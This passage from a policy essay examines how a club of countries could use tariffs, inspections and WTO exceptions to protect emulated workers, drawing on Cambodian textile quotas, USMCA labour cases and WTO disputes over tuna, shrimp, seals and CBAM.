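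Even an unedited emulation might be afraid to talk. Inside Trade reports that an independent board found violence, threats and blacklisting against Mexican workers involved in labour complaints under the North American trade agreement, and called for stronger confidentiality for witnesses. Those workers could go home, but an emulation runs on its employer's computer and cannot know whether an inspector really works for the club. An interview would be more reliable if inspectors moved the emulation, with its consent, to hardware in the club's territory and did not have to send it back.

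### Cambodia's larger quotas for better factories

None of this can happen unless a lax jurisdiction lets inspectors in, and the most obvious thing to offer in return is access to the club's market. The United States made Cambodia such an offer in a textile agreement that began in January 1999. The agreement limited Cambodia's main clothing exports but allowed larger quotas each year if factories substantially complied with labour law. The possible yearly bonus was 14% at first, according to the *First Synthesis Report on the Working Conditions Situation in Cambodia's Garment Sector* (2001). USTR's *U.S.-Cambodian Textile Agreement Links Increasing Trade with Improving Workers' Rights* (2002) announced that the two governments had raised it to 18%, on top of the normal annual increase of 6%.

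Neither government trusted Cambodia's own inspectors, who were paid too little to live on and often took bribes. So they turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that had never inspected factories before. Its monitors checked 156 items at each factory. The first report on a group of factories gave only overall results, but after a second visit the ILO named each factory and listed what it had and hadn't fixed. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski 2005) describes an early flaw in the scheme, which let factories refuse inspection and still share in the country's bonus. The government fixed this by restricting export quotas to factories that took part.

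The United States awarded bonuses of 9% for each of the first three years, then 12% and 18%. Employment in the factories rose from about 80,000 in 1998 to 220,000 at the end of 2004. Polaski's figures for 121 factories that the ILO had inspected twice show uneven results for working conditions.

| Subject | Factories with no problems left | Factories that fixed some | Factories that fixed none |
|---|---|---|---|
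| Wages | 35 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 52 | 26 | 43 |
| Safety and health | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Freedom to form unions | 24 | 67 | 30 |

More than a third of the factories fixed none of their problems with working hours, which are the closest match to rest for emulations. Polaski, who had helped develop American policy on trade and labour, judges the scheme largely successful. As evidence that buyers valued good conditions for their own sake, Polaski notes that exports outside the quotas grew by 302% from 1999 to 2002, against 45% for exports inside them. But quotas limit exports, so exports outside them would probably have grown faster anyway.

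The reward ended with the worldwide quota system after 2004. Cambodia kept the monitoring, and Polaski expected it to continue attracting buyers. Human Rights Watch later found that the programme had lost influence without the trade incentive, although factories still had to join it to get an export licence. A club for emulations could copy the yearly reward by lowering its tariff whenever inspections showed an improvement, but the reduction would be valuable only while other countries still faced the tariff.

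### Action against single factories in Mexico

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which replaced an earlier one in 2020, punishes individual workplaces instead of rewarding a country. Its rapid response mechanism covers the rights to form unions and bargain collectively. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) explains the steps:

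1. Anyone can send the American government a petition about a workplace, and officials have 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible.
2. If it is, they ask Mexico to review the case, which Mexico has 45 days to do.
3. If Mexico finds a violation, the governments try to agree on a remedy. If they disagree, the United States can ask for a panel of labour experts.
4. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits from the workplace's goods or impose penalties, and after repeated violations it can refuse them entry.

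The United States can put pressure on the factory before the result is known. In April 2026 it asked for a review of a balloon factory in Guadalajara and suspended the final customs settlement of its goods, as USTR announced in *United States Seeks Mexico's Review of Alleged Denial of Workers' Rights* (2026). The suspension leaves importers unsure what duty they will eventually owe.

By mid-October 2026 the United States had brought at least 50 cases, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker for trade-compliance staff. Three had ended in panel rulings. Panels found violations at a call centre and, after a site visit, at a mine. In the remaining case the panel decided it had no jurisdiction. The call centre is the closest of the three to emulated work, and it reveals a gap in the mechanism, because customs officers cannot stop services delivered by telephone.

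Some workers have gained a lot from the mechanism. An independent union won an 8.5% pay rise at a General Motors plant with 6,500 employees. But Brookings puts the number of workers who had benefited by January 2025 at 42,000, out of more than five million manufacturing workers in Mexico. One company closed its factory after two petitions, although it was already facing bankruptcy. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* quotes a United Steelworkers official who said the mechanism had helped in some places but "has not actually changed the reality". St. Pierre (2026) reports in *Steelworkers join Canadian and Mexican unions in calling for improved labour rights* that unions in all three countries now want the mechanism to cover more rights and every export sector, and that they complain of flawed investigations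 and slow panels.

The mechanism's future is uncertain because on 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA for another 16 years. The agreement stays in force until 2036, but the three governments must now review it every year (Mendoza 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). The American government has already asked for public comments on the next review (Neuffer 2026, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*). The labour rules have not changed so far, and ICPA expects the hardest negotiations over them to run into 2027.

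A club would have to adapt this mechanism for data centres. An employer could copy its emulations to a new address during the review, so penalties would have to apply to the owner rather than the site. Even 45 days could be too slow. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through about 123 years in that time, and a copy that worked a single eight-hour shift would have ended long before the review did. Remedies such as back pay and reinstatement need a worker who still exists. A duty to store emulations after their jobs end would keep them available as witnesses and make it possible to compensate them.

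### Guatemala and the need to show an effect on trade

In April 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, which it had promised to do in the 2004 trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR). Nine years later, in June 2017, an arbitration panel ruled against the United States, partly because the agreement covered only enforcement failures that affected trade, and the panel did not find that Guatemala's had. Pauwelyn notes in *Is Globalization Finally Re-balancing?* that a footnote in the USMCA makes an effect on trade much easier to prove.

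A requirement like Guatemala's would give emulations the least protection against some of the worst abuses. An exporter that skips the whole floor saves $28 on $100 of drawings, which might well affect trade. But in the earlier breakdown of the floor's costs, an exporter that copies people without consent and otherwise treats them properly saves only $0.70. Mistreating an emulation that serves only local customers might not affect trade at all. A club would do better to make the mistreatment itself the violation, whether or not it affects trade.

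Guatemala had promised to enforce its laws, but its promise was poor evidence of what happened in its factories. Pauwelyn cites a study covering 1981 to 2011, which found that countries that ratified the ILO's core conventions tended to respect workers' rights less. The study attributes this to ratification making a government look good and relieving the pressure on it to improve. The club would therefore have to find out whether each country enforced its floor, even to apply a uniform tariff.

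### Who has to prove what

In the Mexican cases, the accuser needs credible evidence before any action is taken against the factory. Mexico itself has begun to put the burden of proof on avocado exporters. Since 1 October 2026 they have needed a certificate of compliance with labour and social-security law to export, and ICPA reports that 124 exporters had one within a week.

A club should first have to show some reason to suspect that emulations did the work, such as a price too low for human labour or a large amount of unexplained computing. Otherwise, a human architect abroad could have to prove that her designs were human work. Once the club has shown a reason, it can reasonably ask the employer for proof of hours and treatment, since the employer holds the records. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear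 agreements.

The draft treaty on superintelligence goes further and would require AI hardware to be switched off whenever inspectors could not be sure what it was being used for. This rule is cautious for machines that train AI models, but in a data centre full of emulations it would stop the people the inspectors had come to protect. A club would therefore have to insist that the emulations be stored and run again somewhere else.

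A worst-case default value, like the one in CBAM, is a milder way to shift the burden of proof to the exporter. The club would charge $36.40 on each batch of drawings unless the exporter proved how many hours its emulated workers worked and how it treated them. A large exporter that meets the floor would have a strong reason to disclose its records, but a small one might not be able to afford the audit.

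| Exporter | Cost of the drawings | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the floor and proves it | $128 | $0 | $128 plus the audit |
| Keeps the floor without an audit | $128 | $36.40 | $164.40 |
| Has no floor but proves its hours | $100 | $28 | $128 plus the audit |
| Has no floor and no audit | $100 | $36.40 | $136.40 |

An exporter that kept the floor but had no audit would have the most expensive drawings of all, and could save $28 a batch by abandoning the floor. In Cambodia the ILO's monitoring cost about $3,500 a year for each factory, while private inspections in the region could cost $10,000. The exporter would have to sell 97 batches a year to recover the cost of an audit at the ILO's price, or 275 at the private price.

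The club could instead accept exporters' word and audit a random sample. Suppose it audits a share q of them, an audit exposes a false claim with probability d, and the penalty is F for each batch. Lying about the floor saves $28, so it stops paying when

q × d × F > $28

If the club audits one exporter in twenty and catches half of the liars it audits, the penalty for lying has to exceed $1,120 a batch, more than eleven times what the drawings are worth. Small foreign firms could disappear rather than pay it. The club could demand a deposit, but honest small firms would also struggle to afford one.

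It would be fairer for the club to pay for small exporters' audits. The American and Cambodian governments paid $1.2 million of the first $1.4 million spent on the ILO's monitoring, and the factory owners paid the rest. The monitors were local people who spoke the workers' language and could meet them away from the factory. The equivalent for emulations would be a publicly funded inspectorate with its own hardware, on which a worker could talk without its employer listening.

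## Whether such measures would be lawful and fair

Suppose the club's inspectors find that the emulations behind the $100 drawings never rested. WTO rules may still bar the club's members from penalizing the drawings for that. These rules limit treating one country's products worse than another's, and a lax jurisdiction that also belongs to the WTO could complain that the club's members had broken them.

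### Two identical drawings

The main rules for goods come from the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) explains the most important ones. A government must treat all WTO members equally and must not favour domestic goods over imports. It must keep its tariffs within the limits it has agreed to, and generally may not ban imports or restrict their quantity.

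The rules on equal treatment apply to "like" products, and governments disagree about whether different process and production methods can make two products unlike. WTO panels usually compare physical properties, uses, customs classification and consumers' tastes. Drawings by rested and unrested emulations would match on the first three. The club could argue that consumers see them differently, but if most buyers did, they would refuse the $100 drawings without government action. Many poorer countries oppose counting production methods because it would let importers penalise almost any foreign law that affects how people work.

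The club would therefore probably need one of the exceptions in GATT Article XX. Some cover measures "necessary to protect public morals", measures to protect life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources. Another covers the products of prison labour, though a panel would probably take that to mean the work of convicts. The article's opening paragraph, called the chapeau, limits all of these exceptions by forbidding disguised restrictions on trade and "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same conditions.

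### Tuna, shrimp and seals

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and boats that netted the tuna also killed many dolphins. The United States banned tuna from countries whose boats killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a GATT panel ruled in its favour. The panel reasoned that the American rules concerned fishing methods rather than tuna as a product, and that Article XX did not let a country protect animals outside its own jurisdiction. It also objected that Mexico could not know the American rate in advance. A second panel ruled against the United States in 1994, after a complaint by the European Community. GATT members adopted neither report, so neither became binding.

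The shrimp case gave importers more freedom. An American law of 1989 banned shrimp from countries that did not make their boats use nets from which sea turtles could escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, accepted that turtles were an exhaustible natural resource and that a country could set conditions on how foreigners caught shrimp. But it found that the United States had applied the law in an arbitrary way:

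- it expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own;
- it negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants;
- it gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt, and the complainants four months;
- it refused shrimp caught with the right nets if the country they came from was not certified.

The United States kept the ban but revised how it applied the law, and the Appellate Body rejected a further challenge from Malaysia in 2001. The Appellate Body left open whether a country may protect animals with no connection to it, because the turtles in the case migrate through American waters. Emulations in a foreign data centre might have no such connection to the club.

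The dispute over seals is a better precedent because it depended on what the importing public believed. In 2009 the EU banned most seal products, largely because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunts cruel. It exempted hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and hunts to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained to the WTO. In 2014 the Appellate Body agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals but found that the EU had not justified the indigenous exception under the chapeau, according to the WTO's *EC – Seal Products* (2021). Indigenous hunters can cause seals the same pain, and the EU had not explained how exempting them was consistent with its concern for seals. In practice the exception also favoured Greenland over Canada. The EU narrowed its exceptions in 2015 and kept the ban.

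The seal case could also help a club that struggles to inspect foreign data centres. Canada and Norway had suggested that the EU admit products certified as humane. The Appellate Body accepted that this was not a realistic alternative, partly because the hunts would be difficult to monitor.

### Public morals and emulated work

A club that relied on the WTO's public morals exception would have to show that its own people think mistreating emulations is wrong, but not that emulations are conscious. ASIL's *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary on the seal case, notes that governments have fairly wide latitude to define their own public morals, but that the concern must be genuine. By contrast, the exception for life or health might require a panel to decide whether software can be alive.

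If the drawings counted as a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would apply. Its Article XIV has a similar public morals exception and chapeau. In the main precedent, Antigua complained that the United States kept out its gambling websites. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost on the chapeau because another American law seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. A club would have the same problem if it kept out drawings by unrested emulations but let its own armed forces or technology companies run emulations without rest.

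The public morals exception could invite abuse. In 2013 Opinio Juris' *Morality Play at the WTO* predicted that governments would use it to defend measures against intellectual-property piracy and against Chinese goods. The United States later used it to defend tariffs on Chinese goods as a response to what it called theft of technology. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that rules against theft could be a matter of public morals, but found that the United States had not explained how tariffs on the products it chose would help protect those morals.

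That ruling matters most for a club tariff on everything a lax jurisdiction sells.

| Instrument | Rule it would probably break | Best defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched charge | Equal treatment of like products | Exporters can avoid it by proving good treatment | Looks like protection against cheaper rivals |
| Uniform tariff | Agreed tariff limits and equal treatment of members | Puts pressure on the government that could pass a floor | Covers fruit and furniture |
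| Ban on emulated work | No import bans | Closest to the seal case | Could exclude work by well-treated emulations |

The matched charge restricts trade least but fits the moral argument worst. The $28 charge equals the amount by which the lax jurisdiction undersells the club, so a panel could conclude that the club wanted to protect its firms. The club would also struggle to argue that the public finds unrested work intolerable while allowing that work in for a $28 charge.

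The ban would be the easiest to defend if the club admitted drawings from any employer that proved it treated its emulations well. But that exception would make the ban harder to enforce, because employers could split their workforces in two. For the uniform tariff, the club would have to explain how taxing furniture helps emulations. It could answer that only a broad tariff gives a government enough reason to pass a floor, but this argument rests on economic models, and no panel has ruled on a tariff of this kind.

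### Two ways to fit a club into trade law

Nordhaus wanted to amend trade law to allow climate clubs. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, replied in April 2026 that the two amendments WTO members have passed took about twenty years. They propose a club that governments could start under the existing rules. Its members would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with targets every five years. They would put high tariffs on carbon-intensive products from non-members and a tariff of up to 10% on most other imports from them. They would also tax their own exports of carbon-intensive products to non-members. A member that missed its targets would face tariffs too.

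Mavroidis and Tarr rely mainly on the exception for exhaustible natural resources, because WTO members have adopted a panel report that says limiting greenhouse gases helps conserve such a resource. They argue that discrimination is not arbitrary if it is reasonably related to the measure's aim. Following the shrimp case, they would let each country choose how to cut its emissions. They admit that their plan raises unsettled questions but expect a panel to uphold it.

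An emulation club could also let countries choose their own methods, by accepting any law that gave emulations equivalent rest. But emulations are not a natural resource, so the club would have to use the public-morals exception, which is stricter than the conservation exception because it requires a measure to be *necessary* for its aim, not just *related* to it.

A 10% tariff would also be too low to secure much of a floor. A lax jurisdiction that sells the club 60% of its emulated output and nothing else would lose at most $6 per $100 of output, less than the $7 cost of consent checks and storage. Suppose another country sold the club $20 of drawings and $180 of fruit and furniture for every $100 of its emulated output. The tariff on that $200 would cost it $20, enough to secure consent checks and storage but not the floor, which costs $28.

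In *A Pragmatic Approach to Carbon Border Measures*, Meyer and Tucker (2021) propose a carbon customs union, beginning with steel, whose members would put a common tariff on carbon-intensive imports from outside and choose their own ways to cut emissions at home. A uniform carbon tax would make it easier to comply with WTO rules, but many countries cannot pass one. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and the United States Congress seemed unlikely to adopt one. Meyer and Tucker conclude that WTO consistency "should take a backseat" to what countries can enact, that members should renegotiate the rules, and that panels should interpret the exceptions more broadly in the meantime.

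Their case depends partly on urgency, since an amendment that took twenty years would be useless if the emulation economy doubled every month. But every government that wants a tariff can claim urgency. A club that ignored the rules would also find it harder to object when others ignored them.

### Russia's case against CBAM

No WTO panel has yet ruled on CBAM. Russia began the first dispute over it in May 2025. The EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026, but a second request succeeds automatically (dpa-AFX, *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln*, 2026). The WTO set up the panel on 25 September. Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties (bangkokbiznews, *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’*, 2026).

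Russia objects to the EU's default values and calculation methods, which it says discriminate against products by origin and take too little account of other countries' climate policies (summarised in Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia brings WTO claims against CBAM and other countries express serious concerns*). Russia also calls the EU's free allowances an illegal export subsidy. Garg explains that an industry's exports help determine whether it qualifies for the allowances.

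The EU says that both policies comply with WTO rules. But it also says that Russia cannot expect to rely on those rules for better access to the European market while it wages war on Ukraine. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU will deal only with the panel, not with Russia.

An emulation club's default values would face a similar challenge, because the club's own firms would never pay the $36.40 charge for missing records. To defend the charge, the club would have to show that foreign employers had a fair and affordable way to prove the real figures.

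### What happens when a government loses

A ruling may have little effect, because a government that loses before a panel can usually block the report by appealing. A panel report has no legal force while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States stopped new appointments to it. The EU blocked a report this way in November 2025, in a dispute with Indonesia over steel (Bahamas Trade Info, *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*, 2025). The United States did the same in February 2026, after a panel report on some of its clean-energy tax credits (Bahamas Trade Info, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, 2026).

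Governments still accept some rulings. In August 2026 the EU chose not to appeal a report on duties on Indonesian fatty acid, because the points it had lost had no material effect on what it had to do (EEAS's *EU Statement at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 28 August 2026*). Compliance is harder when a ruling is costly or unpopular. After losing a dispute over palm oil, the European Commission changed its rules, but in July the European Parliament objected and stopped the changes from taking effect (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*). Some WTO members, including the EU but not the United States, have agreed on a substitute appeals system among themselves.

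Even when the WTO's appeals system worked, it did little for small countries. After the gambling case, the WTO allowed Antigua $21 million a year in retaliation against American trade, but the United States still did not open its market. A small jurisdiction with lax rules could win its case against the club and gain as little. The club could also enforce its measure for years before a ruling and owe nothing for that period, because the WTO does not award compensation for past losses.

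### The charge of disguised protection

India warned at the opening session of the 2025 UN climate conference that unilateral climate-related trade measures "risk becoming instruments of protectionism". IndiaSpend's *The Other Tariffs Parties Have To Address At COP30* reports that India spoke for about 24 developing countries and for a group that includes Brazil, South Africa and China. Environment ministers from the BRICS group of emerging economies rejected carbon border measures in August 2026 (Choubey 2026, *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers*).

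One complaint is that the EU applies its own carbon price to countries that had no say in it. Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) notes that CBAM has no exemption for poor countries, and that the EU published its default values only in December 2025, a month before importers began to owe the charge. The chapter quotes a South African estimate that CBAM could affect 28,000 jobs and $2 billion of iron and steel exports. According to the chapter, the total effect on developing countries is expected to be limited at first, but a few countries depend heavily on the goods that CBAM covers.

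Bargaining power also affects who accepts such rules. According to an unnamed source in Kanth (2026), *WTO: Talks on trade-related climate measures amid rising tensions*, the EU got CBAM in "through the backdoor" by offering India better access to its market in a trade deal. A lax jurisdiction might likewise sign a welfare floor to gain access to the club's customers, without agreeing with it.

Poorer countries made a similar objection when the United States and some European governments wanted a labour clause at the WTO. In Singapore in 1996, members affirmed their support for basic labour standards but left them to the ILO, rejected their use for protectionism, and agreed not to question the comparative advantage of low-wage countries. At the Seattle conference in 1999, President Clinton said he eventually wanted trade sanctions to enforce labour standards. Developing countries were furious,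 and the conference collapsed, though it had other problems. WTO members have never adopted a labour clause.

### Duties on social dumping

The legal scholar Greg Shaffer, quoted in the blog post *Responding to "Social Dumping" with Tariffs*, proposes letting countries act against "social dumping", meaning the sale of products made under exploitative conditions at lower prices than domestic ones. A government would have to show sustained violations of listed labour rights in the exporting country, such as those against forced labour and excessive hours, and that rising imports from that country had injured a domestic industry or threatened to. It could then charge a duty large enough to offset the injury. It would not have to prove that the violations had caused the rise in imports, so the United States could not lose a case for lack of that proof, as it did against Guatemala.

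Shaffer adds protections against abuse, including hearings for exporters and consumers, international review, and possibly compensation for countries that a government wrongly targets. Low wages that reflect low productivity would not count as a violation.

The injury test fits emulations poorly because it measures harm to the club's firms. If a lax jurisdiction had sold the same number of drawings each year, the club could not impose a charge, however badly the emulations lived. Shaffer also notes that a country relying on the existing public-morals exception would have to show moral concern for foreign workers rather than a wish to protect its own. An emulation club could make that argument more credibly if it dropped the injury test and spent none of the revenue on its own firms.

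The post argues that such duties would hold back development, because every industrialised country went through a period of bad working conditions. It favours helping employers in poor countries pay for better conditions, and predicts that duties would provoke retaliation. The development argument is weaker for emulations, because a copy that ends after an eight-hour shift cannot share in later prosperity as factory workers or their children could.

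A floor would not take away a poor country's natural advantages either. Suppose cheap electricity reduces the cost of an emulation-hour to $0.80, and the floor requires 3.2 hours of rest after each eight-hour shift. The rest raises the hourly cost to $1.12, and the drawings then cost $108.40, still $19.60 less than the club's. The country could compete without denying its emulations rest. Its people could still lose income if buyers ordered fewer drawings, and might have few other industries to turn to.

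Defenders of border measures offer several ways to soften such losses. The chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, Bernd Lange, wants to give South African carmakers more time to adapt to EU climate rules (Fabricius 2026, *European Parliament trade chair says SA needs time to adapt*). Mavroidis and Tarr would give developing countries with low emissions until 2055 to reach net zero, charge them lower tariffs if they stayed outside the club, and set up a fund like the Montreal Protocol's for poorer members.

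Exemptions are riskier for emulated work than for steel because employers could quickly copy their workers into an exempt country. A club could limit each exemption to a fixed number of hours of emulated work a year.

The club would also need to attach conditions to any revenue it returns. In the earlier example, it bought 400 unprotected batches a year and collected $11,200. If it returned that money unconditionally to the lax jurisdiction's government, the government would earn more by exporting more unprotected work. The club could instead spend the money on inspections and storage in that jurisdiction.

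### When the workers have no vote

Indian steelworkers can vote, so India's government has some claim to speak for them when it objects to CBAM. A lax jurisdiction's government would have no such claim to speak for emulations that could not vote. Its objection might accurately describe what its human residents would lose, but it would be little evidence of what the emulations wanted.

The club might not represent emulated workers. Its voters would include human engineers who want less competition, and emulations in the club might have no vote. Giving each copy a vote would be dangerous, because an employer could copy a loyal worker a million times before an election. The emulations might also disagree with the club, since the willing copies Hanson describes would rather work for little than not exist. Before setting its minimum standards, a club could consult emulations chosen at random from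 different originals, both in its own territory and abroad.

### Countries that do not think anyone is being harmed

Most governments that resist carbon charges accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but a government without a welfare floor might sincerely believe that emulations feel nothing. Idaho and Utah have laws against legal personhood for AI, and legislators in several other US states have introduced similar bills, some of which would declare that AI cannot be conscious.

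In interviews between February and April 2026, all 27 experts on digital minds who discussed these bills had concerns about them. Some thought governments should not legislate on scientific questions about consciousness, and others feared that a ban on personhood would be premature. But the experts generally agreed that today's AI systems should not have rights, and nearly all of the 29 interviewed opposed legislating on digital minds for now. Several expected religion to shape people's views, and several thought China might be more open to the idea of digital minds than Western countries.

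This evidence concerns AI in general, and legislators wrote these bills with chatbots in mind. A scanned human who remembers a childhood might persuade many people whom a chatbot would not. A country could also deny emulations personhood and still set minimum welfare standards for them, just as many countries ban cruelty to animals, which are not legal persons. A law that declares emulations incapable of consciousness would leave much less reason for such standards.

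A club could test how sincere such a disagreement was by looking at how a country treated its own emulations. If the country let the emulation of a rich citizen keep property and sign contracts but treated emulated engineers as equipment, it would be hard to believe that it saw emulations as mere software. The disagreement would look more sincere if the country denied standing to all emulations, including those of its own leaders.

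A sincere mistake could still cause enormous suffering, and some defenders of slavery were sincere too. But a country's sincerity affects how much pressure a club can fairly apply. Refusing to buy the drawings would keep the club's own customers from paying for treatment they consider wrong, while leaving the other country free to act on its own view. The EU's ban on seal products worked this way, and Canada still allows seal hunting. A tariff on the country's fruit and furniture would punish farmers and carpenters until their government changed its position on who can suffer.
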